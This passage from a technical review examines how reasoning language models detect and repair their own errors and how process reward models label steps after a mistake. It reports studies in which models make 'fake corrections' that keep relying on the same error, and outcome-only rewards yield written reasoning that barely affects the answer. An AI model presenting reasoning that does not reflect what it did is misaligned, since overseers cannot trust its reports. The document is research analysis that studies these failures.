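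In OLMo-3, the frequency of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining, when the developers added thinking traces to the data. Reinforcement learning then raised it to about 12.7. But when Kou and colleagues ran a different version of GRPO from the same base model, the word did not become more frequent, so the training recipe matters too.

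Liu and colleagues found reflection in nearly all base models, including ones that Kou and colleagues classify as lacking "wait". The two results are compatible because the groups counted different words. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their keyword list because it gave too many false positives, and searched instead for phrases such as "double-check" and "re-evaluate". They also used a language model to look for reflection that contained none of these keywords. A model can evidently re-examine its work without writing "wait", and can learn to solve many more problems without starting to use the word.

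An older experiment by Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, helps explain why the training data matters so much. They trained models on computer-generated word problems in which they could control every error. Just after a model trained only on correct solutions began a step it could not yet compute, a simple classifier could detect the mistake from the model's internal activations about 60% of the time, but the model continued anyway. When the pretraining data included wrong steps followed immediately by corrections, the model learned to correct itself and became more accurate. Light fine-tuning on the same kind of data, after error-free pretraining, brought no significant improvement. Detecting an error and correcting it thus appear to be separate skills, and correction seems to require more training.

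### How often models change their answers

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, compared the first and final answers in 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Four of the models were trained with reinforcement learning and four by distillation, which means imitating the traces of another, usually stronger, model. A language model located every candidate answer in each trace, and human checkers judged 94% of a sample of 426 extractions to be correct.

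Kang and colleagues use "reflection" narrowly, to mean the text between one candidate answer and the next. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% is the share of all reflections that are corrective, which makes repair look rarer than it is. If a model proposes 53, corrects it to 47 and then confirms 47 eight more times, only one of its nine reflections (about 11%) is corrective, even though it repaired its only error. Kang and colleagues also found that models reflect more on easy problems, where the first answer is usually right and needs no correction.

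The accuracy gain is easier to interpret because it sets a minimum for the recovery rate, r. Spoiling can only reduce the gain, so r must be at least the gain divided by 1 − a. A gain of 3 points means r is at least 10% if the model starts right 70% of the time, and at least 30% if it starts right 90% of the time. A strong model can therefore repair a fair share of its errors and still show only a small gain.

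Kang and colleagues then looked at what models learn from reflective traces. They built six datasets by cutting correct traces off after one to six candidate answers and having the original model write a final response. They then fine-tuned two ordinary models on these datasets, which all had the same number of tokens. Models trained on traces with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. The experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it shows that training on text full of reflection can make a model more accurate without making it noticeably better at fixing its mistakes.

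Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *FoE*, arguing that the alternatives a model tries after its first full solution do more harm than good. They divided each trace into the first solution and the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

Their percentages leave out cases in which the first and later solutions are both right, which makes the harm look larger. In the 100-trace example, this would remove 68 traces, and the remaining 32 would be 6% right to wrong, 75% wrong to wrong and 19% wrong to right. That 6% is more than double the true spoiling rate of 2.9%. Their percentages still give the recovery rate, because it depends only on cases that start wrong. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, it is 7.1 ÷ (7.1 + 79.9), or 8.2%. Across all ten combinations of model and dataset, it ranges from 1.1% to 8.2%.

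In each of those ten combinations, Jiang and colleagues found that later solutions changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. Yet Kang and colleagues found a net gain for all eight of their models, and both groups tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. The results may disagree because Jiang and colleagues judged the later solutions, while Kang and colleagues judged the model's final answer. These can differ, since a model can try an alternative, get it wrong, and still return to its original answer.

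### True, refused and fake corrections

A model may fail to repair an error because it doesn't detect it or because it can't fix it. To separate the two, Jiang and colleagues inserted prompts into Qwen3-8B's traces stating that there was an error. They focused on errors in the first fifth of a trace and sorted the model's responses into three categories.

- **True correction:** the model finds the error and fixes it. Step s5 of the divisibility trace would qualify.
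- **Refusal to correct:** the model denies the error or leaves it in place, for example by writing "I have checked the addition and 53 is right."
- **Fake correction:** the model changes the wording but continues to rely on the same mistake. It might write "Good point, some numbers are on both lists, so the careful total is 53."

While the model was working on its first solution, 67.1% of its reactions were true corrections, 32.4% were fake and 0.5% were refusals. In later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64.2% and refusals to 31.1%, leaving under 5% true corrections. The model rarely fixed an error that had remained through a whole solution, even when told it was there.

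Because the prompts identified the errors, these figures would overstate what the model does unaided, and they come from only one model. Still, the fake corrections contain the same phrases that usually accompany a repair, so a recovery-aware verifier can't rely on those phrases and has to check whether the later reasoning still uses 53.

### Errors in a model's own output

Another way to separate knowledge from behaviour is to change who appears to have made the mistake. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. At the simplest level, the error is a claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui then calculated what he calls the blind spot:

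blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error and 20% of the time when the error is in its own output, its blind spot is 75%, the relative drop in accuracy. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no further training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted.

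None of the 14 was a reasoning model, however, so none had the kind of training at issue, and the result is weak evidence against outcome-only rewards. It is more useful for explaining where the habit comes from. Tsui counted correction words such as "wait" and "however" in the data that developers use for fine-tuning. The typical example contained none in ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of reasoning traces. This fits what Kou and colleagues found, that models pick up "wait" mainly from training data.

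Tsui also fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples of error correction, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. Experiments by Wu and colleagues are a reason for caution about treating this as a less compute-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning. Their models also became good at correcting errors inserted by someone else, but most of that skill disappeared when the errors were their own.

### Recovery that the text does not show

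All of these methods depend on the model's written reasoning or its final answer, and the two can disagree. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the thinking of four reasoning models. In one example, the model carried the inserted error 3 + 4 = 6 through the rest of its thinking and concluded that the answer was $20, but then gave the correct answer, $18, in its final response.

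On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer after a wrong conclusion in 55% to 78% of cases, but visibly corrected the error in under 6%. A fourth model, Qwen3-4B, visibly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer with no visible correction in another 20.1%. On the harder MATH-500 problems, it visibly corrected the error in 81.9% of cases.

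To test whether the models had memorised the answers to public test questions, Phan and colleagues wrote new problems in the same style, and the effect remained. They also tested whether the models were ignoring their thinking and solving the problem again in the final response. The effect persisted when they hid the question, and when they made the model begin its response with "Based on my thinking above". They conclude that the models detect errors internally, and they found a direction in the models' activations associated with this. Pushing the activations in that direction made the models better at identifying mistakes.

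If a model corrects an error internally without writing down the correction, its output resembles the variant of the divisibility trace that keeps 53 until the end and then gives 47 without explanation. A developer who counts only final answers would record a successful recovery, while one who looks for visible repairs would record a failure. A recovery-aware verifier should credit only repairs that appear in the written reasoning, because it has no access to the model's activations.

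The reverse can also happen, with a model writing out a repair that makes no difference to its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off at every token, and at each cut measured the probability p_k that the model would give the same final answer if it had to answer at once. With p_T as the probability after the complete reasoning of T tokens, the causal importance of the reasoning is the average difference between the two:

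causal importance = (1 ÷ T) × Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model would already have answered 47 after reading only s1, the probabilities barely change and the score is close to zero, so the correction in s5 has little effect on the answer. If the model would have answered 53 until it reached s5, the correction changed its answer.

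Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome-only rewards on 40 separate reasoning tasks. Accuracy generally improved, but the causal importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of the tasks. They also measured how well another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question, and this fell on 17. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On tasks where both ended up low, training the model to answer without reasoning worked about as well.

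Many of these tasks are puzzles that the model can solve without writing anything down, so the result may be less relevant to difficult mathematics. It also concerns the use of reasoning in general, not repairs specifically. But it shows that rewarding correct answers can improve the answers without improving the reasoning. A small amount of fine-tuning on good traces beforehand raised both measures, as did adding rewards for them.

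### Why the recovery rates differ so much

Recovery rates look very different for a model's own errors than for inserted ones. The table's rates for own errors are calculated from the published shares.

| Error | Models | Recovery rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own wrong first solution, AIME 2025 | five, 7B to 70B | 5–8% | Jiang and colleagues |
| Own wrong first solution, GPQA-Diamond | the same five | 1–4% | Jiang and colleagues |
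| Own wrong conclusion after thinking, GSM8K | four, 4B to 32B | 5–11% | Phan and colleagues |
| Inserted arithmetic error, GSM8K | three distilled from R1 | 55–78% hidden, under 6% visible | Phan and colleagues |
| Inserted arithmetic error, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 20% hidden, 43% visible | Phan and colleagues |

These findings conflict less than they seem to. If an error survives until the model states an answer, the model has already failed to catch it, often several times. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes, repairs 80 of them before it proposes any answer, and later repairs one of the remaining 20. Comparing first and final answers would give a recovery rate of 5%, although the model has repaired 81% of its mistakes. So the low rates in the table are compatible with models repairing a substantial share of their mistakes, many of them before the first answer.

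Tests with inserted errors probably overstate that ability. A false statement like 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to spot, and the model had no reason of its own to believe it. A model's own errors usually come from a misunderstanding that is still present when it checks its work. That would explain why the model in Yang and colleagues' runner-speed example repeated its wrong division and approved it before getting it right.

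Most of the models in the table also learned to reason by imitating traces, so their recovery rates provide little direct evidence about outcome-only training. The before-and-after comparisons are more relevant, but their results are mixed. OLMo-3 became better at signalling errors, and the tiny models that could already backtrack got better at searching. But on nearly half of the puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B came to depend less on its written reasoning. Outcome-only training seems to strengthen checking that a model already does, at least under some recipes. There is much less evidence that it teaches a model to make repairs it could not make before.

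The largest commercial models may behave differently. Tsui's method requires inserting text into a model's own answer, which most providers do not allow. He reported blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, both now well behind the leading models. Kou and colleagues covered newer open models, including Qwen3.8-27B, but for these they measured how often the models write "wait", not how often they recover from errors.

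A developer with access to a model can get a better estimate with the method Wu and colleagues used to test realistic errors. The developer collects traces in which the model made its own mistake, cuts each one off just after the mistake, and samples several continuations. For the divisibility trace, the cut comes after s3, and the recovery rate from that mistake is the share of continuations that reach 47, which is also the soft Monte Carlo label for s3.

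Running the test on the model before and after training, using mistakes from both versions, would show whether training made a difference. People should read at least a sample of the continuations to separate visible repairs from hidden and fake ones. Kou and colleagues found that a language model's judgments of whether traces contained real revisions could show the opposite trend from human labels.

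## Labelling the steps that follow a mistake

To train a verifier that credits repairs, a developer needs labels for the steps after a mistake. In the divisibility trace, s1 and s2 are clearly right and s3 wrong, but the labels for s4, s5 and s6 depend on the labelling scheme.

Many researchers avoid labelling steps that follow a mistake. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model simplifying a logical expression drops a pair of parentheses in its second step, which changes the order of operations. Steps 5 and 7 are then valid simplifications of the wrong expression. A grader could mark them right because they follow from what the model had written, or wrong because the expression is no longer the one in the question. The researchers kept each solution only up to its first wrong step. Jia and colleagues also call the correctness of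 individual steps after an error "ill-defined".

Discarding those steps costs little when they only carry the mistake forward, but in the divisibility trace it also removes the repair in s5.

### Error propagation and error cessation

Yang and colleagues label every step 1 (right) or 0 (wrong). A step that contains a mistake of its own gets 0. Two rules cover the other steps that come after an error:

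- **Error propagation:** a step gets 0 if it builds on the earlier error and neither corrects it nor starts a new approach.
- **Error cessation:** a step gets 1 if it corrects the earlier error or starts a new approach that is free of errors.

In the divisibility trace, s1 and s2 get 1. Step s3 gets 0 for the double counting, and s4 gets 0 because it accepts the total of 53. Step s5 gets 1 because it corrects the total, and s6 gets 1 because it builds on the corrected total. Under first-error labelling, the labels never return from 0 to 1.

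The "new approach" clause also applies when the model drops 53 without comment and recounts in blocks of 15. The recount gets 1, as s5 does, even though the model never noticed the double counting. A label of 1 therefore means only that the step is sound, so a developer who wants to reward error detection has to record it separately. A version of s5 that spots the double counting but miscounts the multiples of 15 as 7 gets 0 because it contains a new mistake, even though its diagnosis is correct.

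Giving a long step a single label also loses information. In step 6 of the runner-speed example, the model works out usable speeds for three more runners, then ranks all five using the wrong speed for Briana. The whole step gets a 0, including the useful work.

Yang and colleagues gave a language model judge these rules, along with the problem, the reference answer and the numbered steps. The judge returned a label and a short reason for each step. Under another rule in the prompt, the final step gets 1 if its answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. This rule does not change the label for s6. But if the solution had jumped from 53 to "the answer is 47" without a reason, that last step would also get 1. So would a last step that states the lucky answer of 12 in the face mask problem.

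### Steps that only endorse an error

Step s4 is hard to label because everything in it is true (53 is about half of 100). It still gets 0 under error propagation because it treats 53 as the total and does nothing to correct it. An example from Yang and colleagues supports this reading. In step 7 of the runner trace, the model writes "Wait a minute", lists the same five speeds again and concludes that Carla came second. The judge gave this step 0 even though it makes no new arithmetic error.

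*AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different rule. The benchmark tests whether verifiers can find faulty steps in reasoning about audio clips, and contains 23,497 labelled steps from 3,872 traces. A step that follows an error counts as correct if it only restates the reasoning so far, but as wrong if it uses the error to rule out an option or support a conclusion. Under this rule, "So far we have 53" would be labelled correct, while s4 should be labelled wrong because it offers a reason to believe the total.

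Their instructions to annotators add a test of whether an error is "load-bearing". A step counts as wrong only if it contains a false claim and either the final answer includes that claim or a later step relies on it to derive the answer. Annotators mark a false aside as correct if nothing uses it.

Taken literally, this test can mark a repaired error as correct. In the trace that ends at 53, the answer depends on s3. In the six-step trace, the answer of 47 comes from 33 + 20 − 6. Step s5 reuses the number 53, but only as the sum of the two counts, not as the number of integers divisible by 3 or 5. The derivation of 47 uses neither the false claim in s3 nor anything in s4, so someone following the instructions literally would mark both steps correct. Every step would then be labelled correct, and the labels would not show that the model had repaired an error.

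It also means s3 gets opposite labels in two traces that are identical up to that point. This is workable for a benchmark like this one, where the verifier sees the whole trace before judging any step. A verifier that scores each step as the model writes it could not tell the two cases apart.

The load-bearing test works better for tracking whether an error is still unresolved. The current line of reasoning still depends on the false total after s4, but not after s5. A developer can record that change while leaving s3 marked wrong.

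Labels can also be graded instead of binary. Zhao and colleagues ask the verifiers they test to score steps from −1 to +1, and suggest about −0.6 to −0.8 for a step that carries forward an error scored at −0.8 to −1. On that scale, s4 would score slightly higher than s3.

### Three meanings of "recoverable"

Some labelling schemes sort errors by whether they are recoverable, but the word has at least three meanings in this literature.

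One meaning is that the trace *did* recover, which is a fact about the text (s5 corrects s3). Another is that the model would *probably* recover from this point, which is what Monte Carlo labels estimate. The third is that the argument still holds despite the defect, which is how *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word.

Kong and colleagues' benchmark includes 888 proofs by language models, which experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics checked step by step. The experts separated fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable errors, which a minor correction or an extra line of justification would fix. Both kinds appear in an attempted proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter among smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. In step 5 the model mixes up two sign conventions, which is recoverable. In step 9 it makes a fatal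 error by declaring the only candidate its calculation produced to be the minimum, without showing that a minimum exists. Kong and colleagues had the experts read past the first error because they would otherwise have stopped at step 5 and missed the fatal error in step 9.

The three meanings can give different verdicts on the same error. Suppose, as before, that five of eight continuations from s3 reach 47.

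| Error | Did the trace repair it? | Does the model usually reach 47 from here? | Does the argument survive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| s3, in the trace that ends at 53 | no | yes, 5 of 8 | no |
| s3, in the trace that ends at 47 | yes | yes, 5 of 8 | yes, once s5 replaces the total |
| s1 adds that the last multiple of 3 is 96 (it is 99), and nothing later uses this | no | yes, nearly always | yes |

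The error in the top row is recoverable in the Monte Carlo sense, since the model had a better than even chance of fixing it. In this trace the model didn't fix the error, and the answer of 53 depends on it, so the proof is invalid. Monte Carlo labelling also gives s3 the same expected score in the top two rows, because the continuations start from identical text.

Kong and colleagues designed their labels for finished proofs, and the labels fit thinking traces badly. They define a fatal error as one that prevents the proof from establishing its conclusion, and s3 no longer does that once s5 has replaced the total. But under their labelling rules, a proof with a fatal error is invalid whatever comes later, and the annotation form has no field for a repair. A smaller inconsistency is that recoverable errors need not invalidate a proof under their annotation guide, but under their scoring prompt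 a proof is correct only if it has no errors of either kind. A proof whose only error was the slip about 96 would therefore count as incorrect. Anyone who reuses these labels to train a verifier should probably use the separate records of fatal and recoverable errors instead of the overall verdict.

### Why Monte Carlo labels fail on reflective models

Monte Carlo labelling measures whether a model is likely to reach the right answer, but developers use the result as if it showed whether the step is true. This did less harm when models seldom corrected themselves. Suppose that a continuation from a wrong step recovers with probability q, and that the developer samples n of them. The hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so

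chance that the wrong step gets label 1 = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With eight continuations, a wrong step gets the label 1 in 57% of cases if the recovery chance is only 10%, and in 99.6% if it is 50%. More sampling makes the problem worse. At a 10% recovery chance, 32 continuations raise the rate from 57% to 97%. A soft label avoids that effect, but it converges to the recovery chance q, which does not measure whether the step is true.

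Sound steps can also get the wrong label. If the model finishes a difficult problem correctly only 10% of the time, a sound step has a 43% chance of eight failures, which would give it a hard label of 0.

Both kinds of mistake depend on the model that writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues labelled the steps of 1,000 solutions twice, once with continuations from a Qwen model and once with continuations from a Llama model. They had fine-tuned both models on the same long solutions, yet the two sets of hard labels agreed on only 79% of the steps. Agreement fell across ten groups of solutions ordered from fewest to most steps. A step's truth does not depend on which model continues it, so at least one label is wrong in every disagreement. The two models' average error rate must be at least 10.5%, and it could be much higher, since they can agree on a wrong label.

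The method also takes a lot of compute. Labelling about a million steps with eight continuations each took Yang and colleagues roughly 23,040 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about 83 seconds of chip time per step. They argue that a judge model is more efficient, which is plausible, but they give no comparable figure for the judge's labels.

The judge's labels produced a better verifier. Yang and colleagues trained one verifier on the Monte Carlo labels and another on the judge's labels for the same solutions, then used each to choose among 64 answers to every MATH-500 problem. Accuracy was 78.6% with the judge's labels, compared with 76.0% with the Monte Carlo labels. The gap was wider when the Llama model wrote the answers (51.8% compared with 43.6%).

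### Discounting repairs in Monte Carlo labels

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* keeps Monte Carlo labelling but tries to remove the credit that a wrong step gets from a later repair. The procedure for a step such as s3 is:

1. Sample several continuations and check which ones reach the correct answer.
2. Give each successful continuation to a judge model, which decides whether a later step explicitly revises or rejects s3.
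3. If one does, count that continuation as a failure for the purpose of labelling s3.
4. Calculate the hard or soft label from the adjusted results.

If all five successful continuations from s3 reach 47 by subtracting the double-counted multiples, they become failures and s3 gets 0. Step s4 should get 0 for the same reason. Continuations from s5 have nothing to revise, so s5 keeps its 1.

The table compares the labels each scheme would give the six-step trace, assuming that at least one continuation from every step reaches 47 and that the judge catches every repair.

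| Step | First-error labelling | Hard Monte Carlo | Monte Carlo with repairs discounted | Propagation and cessation rules | Load-bearing test, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| s5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In practice the judge will miss some repairs, and one miss is enough to give a mistaken step a hard label of 1. If the judge catches each repair with probability 0.9, independently, it catches all five only 59% of the time, and s3 gets 1 the other 41%. Since the judge looks for explicit revisions, it could easily miss a continuation that recounts in blocks of 15 and never mentions 53.

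The correction still helped in every comparison. The researchers checked the labels against human labels from PRM800K, using continuations from seven models. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correction raised the labels' F1 by 3.3 to 16.4 points. But accuracy after the correction was only 67% to 69%, so almost a third of the labels were still wrong.

Training a verifier on the corrected labels instead of the uncorrected ones raised its average ProcessBench F1 from 30.4 to 44.3. When the verifier chose among eight answers on four mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.7%, but taking the most common answer still did better, at 75.8%. The researchers then let the verifier replace labels that differed strongly from its own predictions and retrained it over several rounds. This also addresses sound steps that the sampling had marked wrong, and it raised the F1 to 57.4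 and the accuracy to 75.9%.

ProcessBench only tests whether a verifier can find the first error, so the gains show that the verifier got better at rejecting steps like s3, but not whether it learned to accept s5.

### How much the rules improved the verifier

Yang and colleagues used their two rules to produce 1.7 million training samples and trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on them. The problems came from the MATH training set and from AIME exams between 1983 and 2023. The table compares this PRM with the best other verifier on each test.

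| Test | PRM of Yang and colleagues | Best other verifier |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on individual steps | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| Best-of-64, MATH-500 | 81.6% | 77.8% |
| Best-of-64, OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 51.0% | 45.8% |
| Best-of-64, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Step-by-step search with 8 candidates, MATH-500 | 75.0% | 74.0% |

The improvement on individual steps is larger than it looks. One of the other verifiers accepted 99.4% of the correct steps, and 61.3% of the steps it accepted were correct. So at most about 62% of the test steps are correct, and a verifier that accepted every step could score up to 0.76. The best competitor scored 0.768, which may be little better than accepting everything. The new PRM accepted 80.6% of the correct steps, and 85.0% of the steps it accepted were correct, so it was distinguishing correct steps from incorrect ones.

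On the AIME 2024 test, with ten mostly wrong candidate solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 50% to 53% of the problems, compared with 27% to 37% for the three older verifiers.

However, the step-level test was not fully independent. OpenAI's o1 labelled the training example that Yang and colleagues print and also helped to label the test set. Human annotators checked the test labels, but they saw the model's label and reason first, which may have swayed them. They accepted 96.3% of o1's labels, compared with 72.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% for GPT-4o. If o1 has a consistent bias, such as leniency towards vague checks, the new PRM would have learned it in training and scored higher on the test because of it.

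Best-of-64 does not have this problem, because it depends on whether the chosen answer is right. But Yang and colleagues rank solutions by the score of the last step, and their extra rule labels that step for training by comparing the answer with the reference. They therefore trained the PRM to act as an outcome reward model (ORM) at the last step. They did not include an ORM in the comparison, so the 81.6% is weak evidence that the labels on the middle steps helped.

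Their own ablation also supports this. They trained three verifiers: one on the full labels, one on the same solutions cut off at the first error, and one on truncated solutions with enough extra ones to match the number of labelled steps in the full set.

| Best-of-N test | Full labels | Cut at first error | Cut at first error, extra solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, N = 16 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
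| MATH-500, N = 64 | 79.2% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2024, N = 64 | 23.3% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

On MATH-500, training on the extra truncated solutions gave worse results than training on the full labels with 8 candidates per problem (77.0% against 78.6%), but equal or slightly better results with 16, 32 or 64. The AIME results favour the full labels, but AIME has only 30 problems, and the three scores represent 7, 6 and 5 correct answers. Much of the PRM's advantage over older verifiers probably came from accurate labels on long traces, whether or not the steps after the first error were labelled. Labelling those steps did provide more training data per solution.

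The ablation measured only answer selection, so none of this shows that the rules fail at their main purpose. A more direct test would check whether the PRM's scores rise after a repair. Yang and colleagues tested whether verifiers accept error-free and repaired solutions, but they report results only for the three older verifiers, not for their own.

### A procedure for annotators

The propagation and cessation rules are a good basis for labelling, but a single 0 or 1 leaves out too much. An annotator can keep the step labels and also maintain a list of mistakes, working through the trace in order:

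1. **Check the step for a new mistake.** If there is one, label the step 0 and add the mistake to the list as open.
2. **Check whether the step depends on an open mistake.** If it uses or endorses one, label it 0 and note which. Step s4 gets 0 here, with a pointer to s3.
3. **Otherwise, label the step 1.** A neutral restatement such as "So far we have 53" needs a fixed convention. Labelling it 0 is simpler, because the step still presents the false total as the current result.
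4. **Close any mistake that the reasoning no longer uses.** In the six-step trace, the mistake in s3 closes at s5. A fake correction, which changes the wording but keeps relying on 53, leaves it open.
5. **Treat the final step like any other.** Record whether the answer matches the reference in a separate field, so that a lucky answer doesn't turn a bad step into a good one.

At the end of the trace, each mistake on the list gets a status.

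| Status | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired | The final argument no longer uses the mistake, and the model identified and corrected it | s3 in the six-step trace |
| Abandoned | The final argument does not use the mistake, but the model never identified it | 53, when the model recounts in blocks of 15; the slip about 96 |
| Unresolved but minor | The final argument uses the mistake, and a small correction would leave the conclusion standing | "100 ÷ 15 = 6, so there are 6 multiples of 15", where the model should have rounded 6.67 down |
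| Unresolved and fatal | The final argument uses the mistake, and no small correction would save it | s3 in the trace that ends at 53; "there are 2 days in a day" |

For a verifier that reads the trace as the model writes it, the developer should also save the list of open mistakes after every step. The training target at s3 then depends only on the text up to s3, not on whether the model later repairs the error.

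If language models do the labelling, it helps to use two from different families, neither of which wrote the traces. Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and sent the disagreements to people. In a sample of 200 traces on which the two models agreed, two human reviewers agreed with each other on the positions of errors more than 95% of the time. The strongest open verifiers in their benchmark were worse at judging their own traces than at judging other models' traces.

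Annotators should write down the reason for each 0, and someone should check a sample of the reasons. When Kong and colleagues required a model to find the right flaw as well as reject the proof, the average success rate on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 points. A 0 on s3 is of limited use if the judge's reason is that there are 34 multiples of 3, because that judge would have no grounds for recognising s5 as the repair.

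## Modelling errors and repairs as changes of state

A scorer needs to be able to follow labels that drop to 0 at s3 and return to 1 at s5. An ordinary PRM can in principle do this, because it scores each prefix (the solution up to a given step) separately. But it doesn't connect one score to the next, so developers can't use the final answer, which is easy to check, to train its scores for the intermediate steps. Gan, Zhou and colleagues add that connection in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Their method tracks whether the current line of reasoning contains an unresolved error and estimates how each new step changes this.

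### Break and repair probabilities

After each step, the reasoning is in one of two states. It is valid if the argument that the model currently maintains has no unresolved error, and invalid if it has one. Each step t then has two probabilities:

- **The break probability, α_t,** is the chance that the step makes the reasoning invalid, if it was valid before.
- **The repair probability, β_t,** is the chance that the step makes the reasoning valid again, if it was invalid before.

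A step can repair the reasoning by correcting the error or by replacing the argument that contained it, so a fresh count in blocks of 15 is a repair, as s5 is.

Let p_t be the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t. There are two ways for this to happen. Either the reasoning was valid and the step did not break it, or it was invalid and the step repaired it:

p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

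The calculation starts from p_0 = 1 because there is no mistake before the first step, and the verifier uses p_t as its score. The table works through the divisibility trace with illustrative values. The last column sets every β to zero.

| Step | α | β | Score | Score with β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1: 33 multiples of 3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| s2: 20 multiples of 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
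| s3: 53 in all | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s4: 53 seems plausible | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| s5: 53 − 6 = 47 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| s6: the answer is 47 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The chance that the reasoning was valid before s5 and stayed valid is 0.13 × 0.97, or about 0.13. The chance that it was invalid and s5 repaired it is 0.87 × 0.90, or about 0.78. The chance that the reasoning is valid after s5 is the sum of these, about 0.91.

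Suppose the trace had instead ended after s4 with a final step, "the answer is 53", that had the same α and β as s4. Its score would end at 0.16, far below the repaired trace's 0.90. With β at zero, both traces would end at 0.08, and the verifier would have almost no basis for choosing between 47 and 53.

### Predicting the two probabilities

Gan and colleagues built their verifier on Qwen3-4B, an open language model. They added two markers to its vocabulary, one for breaks and one for repairs, and inserted both after the question and after every step. The model processes the marked text once and produces an internal representation, a long list of numbers, at each marker.

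To get α for s3, the verifier joins the representations at the break markers just before and just after s3 and passes them to a small network called a head, which outputs a number between 0 and 1. A second head does the same with the repair markers to get β. Using both representations fits the task because α and β describe what a step changes. Gan and colleagues tested this with beam search, a step-by-step search that keeps several partial solutions at once (here four), and accuracy fell by 2.1 points when the heads received only the representation after the step. Replacing the separate break and repair markers with one shared marker lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

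The representation after s3 depends only on the question and the steps up to s3. The verifier can therefore score a trace while another model is still writing it.

### Training on step labels and final answers

Gan and colleagues trained the verifier with two losses, which measure how badly the scores fit the labels. The step loss applies wherever a step has a label:

step loss = −log p_t if the label is "valid", or −log(1 − p_t) if it is "invalid"

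The outcome loss has the same form but applies only to the last step, where the target is "valid" if the final answer is right and "invalid" if it is wrong. The total loss is the sum of the two losses, each averaged over its own labels. The step labels came from a random fifth of PRM800K. For each solution with step labels, the researchers used three with only a final-answer label.

Nobody has to label breaks and repairs directly. Suppose the labels mark s4 invalid and s5 valid, and the verifier assigns each label a probability of 0.95. Then β for s5 must be at least 1 − 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, because no lower value could produce those scores.

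The outcome loss reaches earlier steps because the last score is calculated from every α and β before it. Training can adjust any of them to make the last score fit the answer. The size of each adjustment depends on how much that step still affects the last score.

A right answer can come from reasoning that never went wrong or from reasoning that went wrong and recovered. With the illustrative values, the second is far more likely for the divisibility trace. The final label adds little evidence that s3 was a good step. Learning that 47 is correct raises the estimated probability that the reasoning was valid after s3 only from 0.098 to 0.103, because s5 already accounts for the right answer.

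Gan and colleagues derive a formula for the size of these adjustments. The table shows its results for the break probability of s3, using the illustrative values. Each number is the strength of the training signal on the break head's raw output.

| Trace | Repair allowed? | Effect of the outcome loss on α for s3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ends at 47 | yes | lowers it, strength 0.005 |
| Ends at 47 | no (β = 0) | lowers it, strength 0.90 |
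| Ends at 53 | yes | raises it, strength 0.075 |

If repair is impossible, a right answer means that no step went wrong, so training pushes hard towards treating the double counting as valid. If repair is possible, most of the signal goes to s5 and raises its β with a strength of 0.076. In the trace that ends at 53, nothing repairs s3, and the wrong answer correctly counts against it.

When Gan and colleagues stopped the outcome loss from adjusting earlier steps but still calculated scores the same way, beam search accuracy fell by 6.7 points and the ProcessBench score fell by 4.0.

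### What the trained verifier learned

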